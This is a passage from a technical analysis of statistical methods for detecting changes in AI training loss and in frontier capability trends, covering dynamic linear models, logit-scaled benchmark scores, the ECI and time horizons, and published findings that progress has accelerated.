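For sudden spikes, a DLM adds little to the median score. Both compare the loss with its recent level, and the median is simpler and harder to distort. A DLM is more useful for slow changes, because the rolling median follows them. In a run of 1.1 million steps, the median covers the last 11,000 steps and lags about 5,500 steps behind a steady rise. The table compares the two methods, assuming 1% noise that is independent between steps and an accurate reference curve for the slow filter.

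| Change in the loss | Median score with a limit of 5 | Slow filter on 500-step blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One-step spike of 20% | Alarm at once | No alarm, since it skips flagged steps |
| Lasting jump of 1% | Less than a 10% chance of an alarm before the median catches up | Alarm after the first full block |
| Rise of 0.1% per 1,000 steps | Average score stays near 0.55 | Alarm after about 2,000 steps |

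A rise of 0.1% per thousand steps would make the loss about 10% higher after 100,000 steps, but the typical score would barely change. The slow filter would detect the rise early and estimate its size. Ten blocks after the change began, a fit to those blocks would give a slope of 0.1% per thousand steps with a standard error of 0.01%. An engineer could use this estimate to predict how much more the loss would rise before the next planned checkpoint.

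The slopes of other logged metrics can be informative too. Late in the *K2-V2* run, the overall size of the model's parameters almost stopped changing once the learning rate fell below 1% of its peak. The engineers suspected that the model had stopped learning and kept the learning rate at that floor instead of letting it fall to zero. A DLM could flag such a stall by estimating when the slope becomes indistinguishable from zero.

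The evidence for these advantages comes from calculations and one 1.8-billion-parameter run, and the advantages shrink if the noise is correlated or the reference curve is poor. A sensible first version would keep the median score and a width rule for spikes, and add a slow DLM that only sends alerts. Engineers could replay the public *K2-Horizon* logs to measure how often it sends alerts during healthy stretches before they let it restart anything. They would still need to track benchmark scores separately, since the sharp drops in the 3.7B model's scores were not visible in its loss.

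## Preparing capability scores for the filter

A benchmark score is based on perhaps a few hundred questions and cannot rise above 100%. Before fitting a dynamic linear model, the analyst has to put scores on a scale where growth is roughly linear and give each one an observation variance. This is fairly easy for successive checkpoints of a single model but harder for records set by different companies' models, because the index used to compare them is itself an estimate.

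### Scores from successive checkpoints

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The science benchmark GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.16/198) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. With a different 198 questions of the same kind, the model could easily have scored 77% or 83%.

The logit, log(p/(1 − p)), removes the ceiling. Its standard error is 1/√(np(1 − p)). For 198 questions:

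| Score | Standard error, points | Logit | Standard error, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 1.39 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 2.94 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 4.60 | 0.71 |

High scores are the least precise on the logit scale, although they look the most precise in percentage points. The logit scale is more useful because a large gain in ability changes only a few answers near the ceiling. On that scale, a rise from 95% to 97.5%, which halves the number of mistakes, counts for about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%.

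The filter can track the logit and use the square of the last column as the observation variance. It is better to calculate that variance from the forecast score than from the new one, so that an outlier does not affect how much weight the filter gives it. A perfect score has an infinite logit, and the usual fix is to add 0.5 to both the number of right answers and the number of wrong answers. If guessing earns 25%, the analyst should rescale the score p to (p − 0.25)/0.75 before taking the logit.

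These standard errors are too large for comparing checkpoints, because every checkpoint answers the same questions. If the set happens to be easy, all the scores rise together, and the increase becomes part of the filter's level estimate. Only answers that switch between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the next add noise. If 20 of the 198 switch, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2.3 points, compared with 4.0 for two separate sets of questions. A standard error of 2.3 points for the difference corresponds to noise of about 1.6 points in each score.

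Averaging several runs of the test also helps, but it only reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers. *K2-Horizon* averages 32 runs on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest with 30 problems. The flagship's final score of 92.5% could still have a standard error of almost 5 points as an estimate of how well it solves such problems in general.

### Skills that appear without a visible change in the loss

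The training loss is an average over all tokens, so improving a skill that affects few tokens barely changes it. Suppose a type of problem takes 20 steps, and the model's chance of getting each step right rises smoothly from 90% to 98%. Its chance of solving the whole problem rises from 12% to 67%. The loss on the tokens that decide those steps falls by 0.085, and if those tokens make up 1% of the text, the total loss falls by less than 0.001. In the largest *K2-Horizon* run, the loss fluctuated by about ten times that amount between batches.

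This example needs no sudden event inside the model, but sudden events do occur. The best-known involves induction heads, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses as a case study of abrupt transitions in learning. Induction heads are mechanisms in a transformer that continue a repeated pattern. When a token recurs, they raise the probability of whatever followed it the first time. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that induction heads form in a short period early in training, and that the loss curve has a small bump at that point. The bump is probably visible because repetition is so common in text. Narrower skills would produce a much smaller one.

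Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, tracked many narrow skills at once. They trained a small language model on 100 million words and tested its checkpoints on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 categories of English grammar. Each category has 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. At every checkpoint they measured the gap between the probabilities the model assigned to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. This gap suits a filter better than the share of correct choices, because it can change even when the model's choice doesn't.

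In 34 categories, the model preferred the grammatical sentences from early on to the end. In 9, it started with the wrong preference and later corrected it. In the other 24, it kept the wrong preference throughout. No category went from right to wrong. Manna and colleagues conclude that most of the grammatical structure was in place by about step 6,000 of 30,800. The total loss does not separate the categories, so you cannot see from it that a third of them ended with the wrong preference.

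The study is less helpful on when each change happened. It dated the changes with a form of CUSUM and with a software package called ruptures. The average date for the 9 late corrections was step 20,367 with CUSUM and step 6,994 with ruptures. For one category of verbs, the averages were 30,000 and 8,200. The form of CUSUM used probably explains much of the disagreement. It picks the date where the averages before and after differ most, without allowing for how few checkpoints lie on one side. Averages of a few checkpoints are noisy, so it tends to pick dates near the ends of the series. Both methods also use the whole series, so neither shows how soon a live monitor would have detected a change.

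#### The drop in the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model

A sudden loss of skill can be just as hard to see in the training loss. After its main run, the 3.7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model underwent extra training on longer and more carefully selected texts. At 20,000 steps into the first stage of this training, its score fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with no spike in the loss. Both scores were higher than before the drop by the next evaluated checkpoint.

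Sampling error can't explain these two drops. The full MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions and GSM8K has 1,319, so their standard errors are at most about 0.5 and 1.4 points, and each drop is more than ten times the standard error for its benchmark. The flagship also had milder episodes on a reasoning benchmark and a programming benchmark during its fourth stage of extra training, again without a noticeable change in the loss.

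The cause is unclear. The model may have temporarily lost the ability, or it may have started writing answers in a form the scoring software did not recognise. A DLM on the logit scores would have raised an alarm at once but could not have distinguished these explanations. Engineers can distinguish them by reading the answers and scoring the same checkpoint again. They can also score the checkpoints saved shortly before and after it, which gives them a short series within hours. An analyst of frontier models cannot fill in the series this way, because nobody can release extra models between two records.

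Some drops and jumps in scores come from changes in the test. *K2-Horizon* used different evaluation protocols before and after the end of main training, and warns readers not to treat the resulting jump as a gain. A filter needs a larger level variance when the protocol changes.

### How the ECI and the time horizon are estimated

The ECI extends the logit idea to many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues assume that a model with capability C scores, on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α,

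score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With α = 0.1, a model 10 points more capable scores 73%. The original version estimated all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version as a Bayesian form of item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams.

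The fit determines capabilities only up to a shift and a stretch. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every α. Fixing two models' capabilities at 130 and 150 sets the scale. Epoch AI also requires at least four benchmark results before it rates a model.

*A benchmark is a sensor* uses the ECI to show that a benchmark is informative only about models near its own difficulty. If α is 0.1 and the benchmark has 198 questions, a score of 50% gives the model's capability with a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 7 points for a score of 99%. When the best models saturate most of the available benchmarks, the observation variance should therefore rise until harder tests arrive.

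Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet scored well on them. A model that does well on one of these benchmarks may therefore get too high a capability score until more results come in.

The time horizon uses the same curve with human time in place of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's standard formula for the chance p that a model completes a task that takes a person t minutes:

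log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

The 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. For a model with a horizon of two hours and b = 0.5, the chance of success is 62% on a one-hour task and 27% on an eight-hour task. When b is this small, success depends only weakly on task length, and an error of 0.4 in the estimate of a moves the horizon by 0.8 doublings.

Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even if ability rose steadily, a filter on the logarithm of the horizon would detect a burst of progress followed by a slowdown. Current horizons are well past 30 minutes, but difficulty may not rise evenly with length among METR's new, longer tasks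 either.

### From a published interval to an observation variance

For a normal distribution, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide and a 95% interval is 3.92. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.95 to 164.88, so the standard deviation is 5.93/3.29 = 1.8 and the observation variance is 3.2. Time horizons have to be converted on the log scale. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.64 doublings, so the standard deviation is 0.93 doublings and the variance is 0.86.

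That interval is lopsided even on the log scale. It extends 1.2 doublings below the 12-hour estimate and 2.5 above it, so a single variance understates the chance that the true horizon is much longer. An analyst who worries mainly about missing an acceleration could calculate the variance from the upper half alone.

The interval also omits some kinds of error. A single number cannot show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The choice of benchmarks can therefore shift the index when a different company's model takes the record. Repeated runs of the same task can also make the scores look too precise. Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of sets, compared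 with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Treating every run as new evidence would therefore make the variance too small.

### Uneven gaps between releases

Let Δ be the time in years since the last reading. For a state made up of a level and a slope, with semicolons between the rows of each matrix, the transition and evolution matrices are

G = [1, Δ; 0, 1]

W = [rΔ + qΔ³/3, qΔ²/2; qΔ²/2, qΔ]

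The first row of G adds Δ times the slope to the level. In W, q is the variance that the slope gains per year, and r is the variance that the level gains per year independently of the slope. The cubic term arises because a slope change early in the gap affects the level for the rest of the gap. With q = 100, slope drift adds a standard deviation of 0.05 points to the level over 16 days and 1.6 points over 153 days. If two models come out on the same day, Δ is zero and the filter makes two updates in a row.

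### What goes wrong when only records count

A model whose score is too high by chance is more likely to set a record and enter the frontier series. This had little effect in December 2024, because o1 was 6 points ahead of the next best model. By August 2026, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic were within 1.5 points of one another. If four models are equally capable and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.8, the highest score will exceed their true level by about 1.9 points on average. The narrowing gap between the top models could therefore have added around one point a year to the apparent slope.

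A similar effect occurs within each model's score. According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human*, Epoch uses a model's best result on each benchmark. A model tested at several levels of effort has more chances of a lucky result than one tested once.

The record series also omits new models that score below the current record. After Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July. At the pace of the previous two years, a new frontier model should have scored about 163 by then. Neither result entered the record series, so neither would affect the estimates of a filter run on it. Filters usually skip the update when a reading is missing, which assumes that the absence is uninformative, but here a long gap is a sign of slower progress. One remedy is to include every flagship release from the leading companies,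 whether or not it sets a record, though someone then has to decide which releases count.

### Errors that the scores share

Errors in ECI scores are correlated across models, because an error in one benchmark's estimated difficulty affects the score of every model tested on it. If the shared error shifts all the scores equally, it changes the level but not the slope. If it stretches the scale, so that scores far from the two fixed points move the most, it also changes the slope.

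Epoch AI's intervals widen away from the fixed point at 150, as they would if the stretch were uncertain. They are 3.6 points wide for GPT-5 Pro, which scores just above 150, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. The 13 records since September 2024 also lie closer to a straight line than the intervals suggest, with a standard deviation around the line of about 1.2 points instead of 1.5. With only 13 records, that difference could be chance.

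Resampling handles errors shared across models better than a single list of variances does. Epoch refits the index on 500 resampled versions of its data and fits a separate trend to each. An analyst could also run the filter on each refitted index, and the spread of the 500 slopes would then include the shared errors.

Refits can also change old scores. Epoch's table of 1 September 2026 gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.97, but Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, which uses a different version of the index, gives it 152. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and 153.06 in the September table. Appending a new score to an old table can therefore create a false jump. After each refit, the analyst should download the whole series and rerun the filter from the start. The analyst should also keep the old versions so that later tests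 use only what was known at the time.

Even a perfectly estimated index may not have units that represent equal steps of real capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure does. A straight line on the ECI could be a curve on another reasonable scale, so a slope change in the index is direct evidence of a change in benchmark performance, but evidence of a change in capability only to the extent that the index's units stay comparable.

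### A filter on the frontier up to Claude Fable 5.2

The Epoch Brief, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the ECI, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the release to 9 November. A local linear trend filter can measure how surprising the score of 174 was, given the 13 records in Epoch's September table.

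The calculation starts from the first of those records, o1-mini's 136.6 in September 2024. The starting slope is 10 points a year with a standard deviation of 10, wide enough that the data mostly determine the estimated slope. The observation variances come from the published intervals. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch fixes its score, so it gets the average variance of the others, 2.1. Fable 5.2 gets a standard deviation of 2 points, about the same as Fable 5's. The level has no drift of its own (r = 0). GPT-6 Astra is missing from the September table, so the main calculation leaves it out.

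The stiff setting has q = 1, so in one year the slope typically drifts by about 1 point per year. The flexible setting has q = 100, which allows a drift of about 10 points per year. The table gives the forecast for each record, with the standardized error in brackets, and the slope after the update. It omits the earlier records.

| Record | Score | Forecast, stiff | Slope, stiff | Forecast, flexible | Slope, flexible |
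|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 152.6 (−1.4) | 11.4 | 152.1 (−0.8) | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 152.7 (0.3) | 11.6 | 151.7 (0.8) | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.6 (1.0) | 12.2 | 153.1 (1.1) | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 155.8 (0.2) | 12.3 | 156.0 (0.1) | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.8 (1.0) | 12.7 | 157.2 (0.7) | 15.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 158.9 (1.4) | 13.2 | 159.9 (0.7) | 18.3 |
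| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 161.1 (0.6) | 13.5 | 163.1 (−0.2) | 17.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 167.0 (3.0) | 15.1 | 170.2 (0.9) | 23.3 |

The stiff filter forecast 167.0 with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the score of 174 was three standard deviations above its forecast. The flexible filter had already raised its slope in the spring, and its uncertainty grew to 4.2 points over the five-month gap, so the same score was unremarkable under its forecast. Yet the score raised the flexible filter's slope from 17.5 to 23.3 points a year, and the stiff filter's only from 13.5 to 15.1. The flexible filter's slope has a standard deviation of 5.7, so its 90% interval runs from about 14 to 33, which includes the old pace.

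Epoch's own trend projected 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 is right at the upper edge, and a new record should exceed that edge about one time in twenty. Under the stiff filter, an upward error this large has a probability of about 1 in 740. Much of the difference probably comes from the shared errors, which Epoch's 500 refits include and the filter leaves out, so I would trust Epoch's wider interval more.

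The stiff filter's result also depends on several choices that the September table cannot settle:

| Change to the calculation | Standardized error for Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation of the new score is 3 instead of 2 | 2.2 |
| November's refit raised the recent records by 2 points | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra's 169 included, assuming a mid-September release | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 included | 3.4 |

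The third row assumes that the other recent records moved as much as Claude Opus 4.5 did between the two versions of the index. In the fourth row, GPT-6 Astra itself has an error of 1.8, so the evidence is spread over two readings instead of one. The last row includes the two disappointing July models that the other rows leave out. They lower the forecast to 166.4, which makes the November score look more abrupt.

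#### What one release cannot settle

The score of 174 could still be an outlier, a level shift or a slope change. Because the series includes only record scores, it would omit a model that scored 169 in January 2027, so a return to the old trend would not show that 174 was an outlier. If 174 were an outlier and progress continued at the stiff filter's old pace, the only sign would be about six months without a new record while the trend caught up.

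Comparing Fable 5.2 with a second model is a quicker way to check whether its score is an outlier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shares the top of the index with Fable 5.2. Two companies' models are unlikely to both score too high by chance, so this result is evidence against an error specific to Fable 5.2. Both scores could still be wrong for a shared reason, such as an incorrect difficulty estimate for a new benchmark.

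Distinguishing a level shift from a slope change will take longer. Suppose the next record comes after the usual 53 days. If the level jumped once and the old pace then resumed, the expected score is about 176. If the pace rose in June instead, it must have risen to about 30 points a year for the score to reach 174 by November, and the expected score is about 178.4. The two forecasts are 2.4 points apart, and a single score has a standard deviation of about 2.

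## Detecting changes of pace in frontier AI progress

Researchers have looked for changes of pace by fitting lines or curves to the whole record of scores. Several analyses found that progress sped up in 2024, and more recent ones found a further acceleration from late 2025. The size and cause of the later change are still disputed. Each finding appeared months after the change it describes.

### A doubled pace in simulation and in the record

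Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method detects an acceleration. They simulated models whose capabilities rise steadily and then suddenly rise faster, along with benchmarks whose difficulty rises at a constant rate. They estimated the capabilities from the benchmark scores alone, then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, estimating the date of the bend as part of the fit. They counted a detection when the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio.

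The earlier figure of two to three months to detect a doubled pace assumes moderate noise. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. To the team's surprise, a fourfold acceleration took almost as long to detect as a doubling.

The method detected accelerations quickly but also raised many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would therefore multiply the odds that one had occurred by only about 2.6, raising a 10% chance to about 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using a detection as a reason to investigate further.

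A ratio of slopes produces many false alarms because it doesn't account for the uncertainty in the new slope. Suppose an index has been rising by exactly 14 points a year, with one reading a month and noise of 2 points. If the software places a bend one month before the latest reading, the new slope has a standard error of 24 points a year. It will then look at least twice as steep as the old one 28% of the time, even though the trend hasn't changed. With two readings after the bend, the chance is 10%, and with three it is 1.5%. Software that can choose the date of the bend has many opportunities to find a false one.

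On the real data, the method placed a breakpoint in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 a year on the paper's own scale. This increase, a factor of 1.95, was just short of the required factor of 2. Ho and colleagues note that an earlier study of time horizons found a similar change, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four in 2024. They call their detection method "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest that methods from time-series analysis or sequential testing might be more reliable.

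Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dates the change to April 2024 and estimates that growth in the best ECI score rose by 90%. For the time horizon, it finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024. These results are only partly independent because they rely on many of the same models.

### Eight curves on four metrics

Epoch AI's broader comparison, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), covered the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code. Epoch fitted eight curves to each metric: a straight line, a line with an optional break, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and conventional models, and five curves that bend upwards. The steepest of these, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a finite date.

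Epoch compared the curves by how well they forecast. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. It also checked whether removing one observation or a short block of observations changed the ranking.

Three of the four metrics showed an acceleration, and the pair of separate lines forecast them best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as conventional ones. Several upward curves forecast individual metrics almost as well, so the comparison can't give a precise growth rate. It also can't show that an analyst in 2024 would have thought to draw two lines.

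WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML's tight limits on attempts and tools differ from what companies train their models for. But the WeirdML record covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three metrics that did accelerate mostly measure programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. Progress in other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

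The growth rates of 14 and 6 points a year come from Epoch AI's update with data from September 2026. Their ratio before rounding is about 2.2. The two lines may also explain why some methods date the change to spring 2024, before the first reasoning model came out on 12 September 2024. On that date, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the conventional line at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. If extended backwards, the lines meet in early February 2024. A fit that has to join its two segments can't represent the jump, so it moves the bend to an earlier date.

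### Signs of a further acceleration from late 2025

#### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. The model being tested designs experiments for eight research problems, and a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, carries them out. The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time a human expert needs to reach a result divided by the time the model needs to reach the same result. A model that needs half as much time as the expert scores 2.

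Jaffe and Sherburn looked for a break with a Chow test, which checks whether separate lines before and after a date fit significantly better than a single line. Because they didn't know the date, they searched for the best one and used simulated resampling to allow for the search. The break fell on 11 December 2025, the day GPT-5.2 was released, and the probability of finding such a strong break by chance was below 0.001. The multiplier's doubling time fell from 14 months (95% interval 6.6 to 54) to 3 months (1.7 to 5.0).

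Jaffe and Sherburn reached a different conclusion from the same runs when they measured the quality of the final result instead of the computing time. The quality measure doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break (p = 0.12).

#### Anthropic's models

METR's estimate for Anthropic comes from the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, to explain the gap.

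*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also estimated the speed-up. Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, and at about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model, from its line of smaller models. Mowshowitz adds that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, with no other change of pace. Scores from unreleased models count against that explanation.

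A jump and a faster pace could also have occurred together. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. The argument for a jump is that Mythos Preview, the first in a family of larger models, was much better than Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model from around the same time. Including a jump leaves less of the gain to be explained by a faster pace. These refits are informal, but they show that the ratio of the new slope to the old one depends on which models the analyst puts on the same line.

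Epoch's public table shows the same sensitivity. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's successive best models gained 13.2 points a year. The next table gives straight-line fits to its later best models, with standard errors in brackets:

| Models included | Points a year | Ratio to earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 (four models) | 14.3 (3.0) | 1.1 |
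| The same, plus Fable 5 | 18.5 (4.5) | 1.4 |
| The same, plus Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 | 24.5 (3.3) | 1.9 |

The Opus models show almost no acceleration by themselves. The last row happens to match METR's estimate, but it combines scores from two versions of the index and omits any Anthropic records between June and November. If the newer version had added 2 points to Fable 5.2's score, the ratio would be 1.7.

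### How late the findings came

METR also found a recent change in OpenAI's pretraining loss, the loss on unseen text before any later stage of training. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) describes METR's report of 24 November 2026 and places the change around March 2026. The next table compares the dates of all these changes with the dates the findings appeared.

| Finding | Date of the change | Publication | Lag |
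|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 1.95 times | April 2024 | Late November 2025 at the earliest | At least 19 months |
| Epoch AI, 90% faster | April 2024 | 17 December 2025 at the earliest | At least 20 months |
| Epoch AI, eight curves | September 2024 | 16 April 2026 | 19 months |
| Epoch AI, 14 against 6 points | September 2024 | September 2026 at the earliest | About 24 months |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | 11 December 2025 | October 2026 | 10 months |
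| Anthropic, at least 1.5 times | October 2025 (METR's date) | Late September 2026 | 11 to 12 months |
| METR, 1.9 times | October 2025 | 5 November 2026 | 12 to 13 months |
| METR, OpenAI's pretraining loss | March 2026 | 24 November 2026 | 8 months |

The 24-month lag overstates Epoch's delay because that page updates an earlier finding. Each lag includes the time it takes for enough evidence to accumulate and the time needed to obtain the data, analyse them and publish. Epoch's table has enough data to estimate the first of these for the 2024 change.

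The first model clearly above the old trend was o1, in December 2024. It scored 142.7, while the top of Epoch's 90% interval for conventional models was about 139. This suggested a jump, but one score could not show that the growth rate had also changed.

To estimate when the new slope became clear, we can run the stiff filter from the previous section on the reasoning models and compare its slope with that of the conventional line, which is 6.4 points a year with a standard error of 1.2. By 31 March 2025, the filter puts the reasoning models' slope at 13.5 points a year, with a standard deviation of 3.6, which gives a 97% probability that it was steeper than the conventional slope. By 16 April, the probability is 99.8%. An analyst therefore needed about seven months of data after the first reasoning model. This estimate is optimistic because the calculation uses scores from September 2026,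 ignores errors that the scores share, and assumes that the analyst already treated reasoning models as a separate group.

Ho and colleagues published at least seven months after that point. Much of this further delay came from having to build a common scale for the benchmarks first. Adding a new model to an existing scale takes much less work, so this part of the delay should be shorter for the next change.

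The delay in the Anthropic case had more to do with access. Anthropic had scores for its unreleased models all along, while METR's investigators worked at the company only from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published a week later. An outsider with only the public table would have found a ratio of 1.1 in late May and 1.4 in June, with large standard errors. It reached 1.9 only with Fable 5.2, four days after METR's report. Even with a better statistical test, an outsider would still have had to wait for new models to come out.

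The wording of official statements can add to the delay. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of 2. In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Readers who saw only the public statement could not tell how close the estimate was to 2.

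For TasteVal, most of the delay probably came from creating the benchmark. Jaffe and Sherburn had to design the tasks and recruit 24 experts before they could compare any models. OpenAI had its pretraining losses from the start, but outsiders could look for a bend in them only after OpenAI released them.

### Objections to the evidence

#### The scale can create or remove a bend

As the previous section explained, a straight line on the ECI could be a curve on another reasonable scale, so any finding of acceleration depends on which scale is used.

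Detection also depends on the choice of measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Someone tracking only pretraining loss would have missed one of the largest gains in the record.

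TasteVal is a milder example, because its two measures, quality and the compute multiplier, capture different things. When results improve slowly with extra computing time, a small gain in quality can correspond to a large saving in time, so the compute multiplier can accelerate while quality keeps rising at its old rate. The saving in time may be more useful for forecasting how fast AI research will go, but it doesn't show that models have started finding much better solutions.

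Comparing companies partly answers the objection about scale. If the ECI exaggerated gains above a certain score, every company's curve should steepen at that score. A November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Epoch's table broadly supports this. OpenAI's best score jumped from 129 to 137 in September 2024, while Anthropic's passed through the same range over the following months and stayed close to its straight line. Anthropic's pace appears to change around 147 to 150, a range OpenAI's models had crossed in mid-2025 without speeding up. A distortion at one point on the scale could not produce both changes.

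#### One curve can mix different groups of models

The frontier consists of whichever models are best at the time, so its slope can change when a different group takes the lead. Suppose one company's models improve by 20 points a year and another's by 10. If the faster company starts behind, the frontier rises by 10 points a year until it catches up and by 20 afterwards. The frontier bends at that point, although neither company has changed pace.

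Epoch's separate lines for reasoning and conventional models deal with part of this problem. They show both a jump and a faster pace, so the steep rise in late 2024 reflected more than a change of leader. But the division depends on judgement, and Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Epoch also notes that reasoning, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer all arrived within a few months. The lines are therefore more reliable as a description of two periods of development than as a measure of the effect of reasoning alone.

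nostalgebraist applies the same objection to METR's finding. If OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once by a factor of about two, Anthropic's change may simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year later. This would also help explain why the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when all developers are included, since some had already accelerated before October 2025. METR agrees in part, because it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but its strongest evidence is redacted, so outsiders can't settle the question.

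#### An S-curve may fit as well

Growth may follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off. Critics of the time-horizon trend argue that the data support this pattern about as well as continued exponential growth. Epoch's comparison of eight curves does not test this claim, because none of the eight levels off gradually.

A standard S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the point of fastest growth. If the time horizon had passed that point when GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, the curve's ceiling could be no higher than 4 hours and 34 minutes. Six months later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval starting at 5.3 hours. Both figures are above that ceiling, so they contradict any standard S-curve with a midpoint before GPT-5.

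The ECI provided a similar test in 2026. By mid-August, no model in Epoch's table had beaten the June record, and a flattening curve would have looked reasonable. Models then set new records of 169 and 174 by November. Neither test rules out an S-curve with a much higher ceiling, because its early part looks almost the same as exponential growth. An S-curve like this would be consistent with the recent acceleration but would change the forecast for later years.

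#### Time horizons depend on the model behind them

METR estimates each system's time horizon separately, then fits a straight line to the logarithms. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* instead uses a single model to estimate task difficulty, ability and growth together. Several growth curves fit the past almost equally well but give very different forecasts. The curves are compared using leave-one-out scores, which measure how well a model predicts each result from the others. Most results have both earlier and later data around them, so this is a weaker test of forecasts than Epoch's method of hiding all data after a given date.

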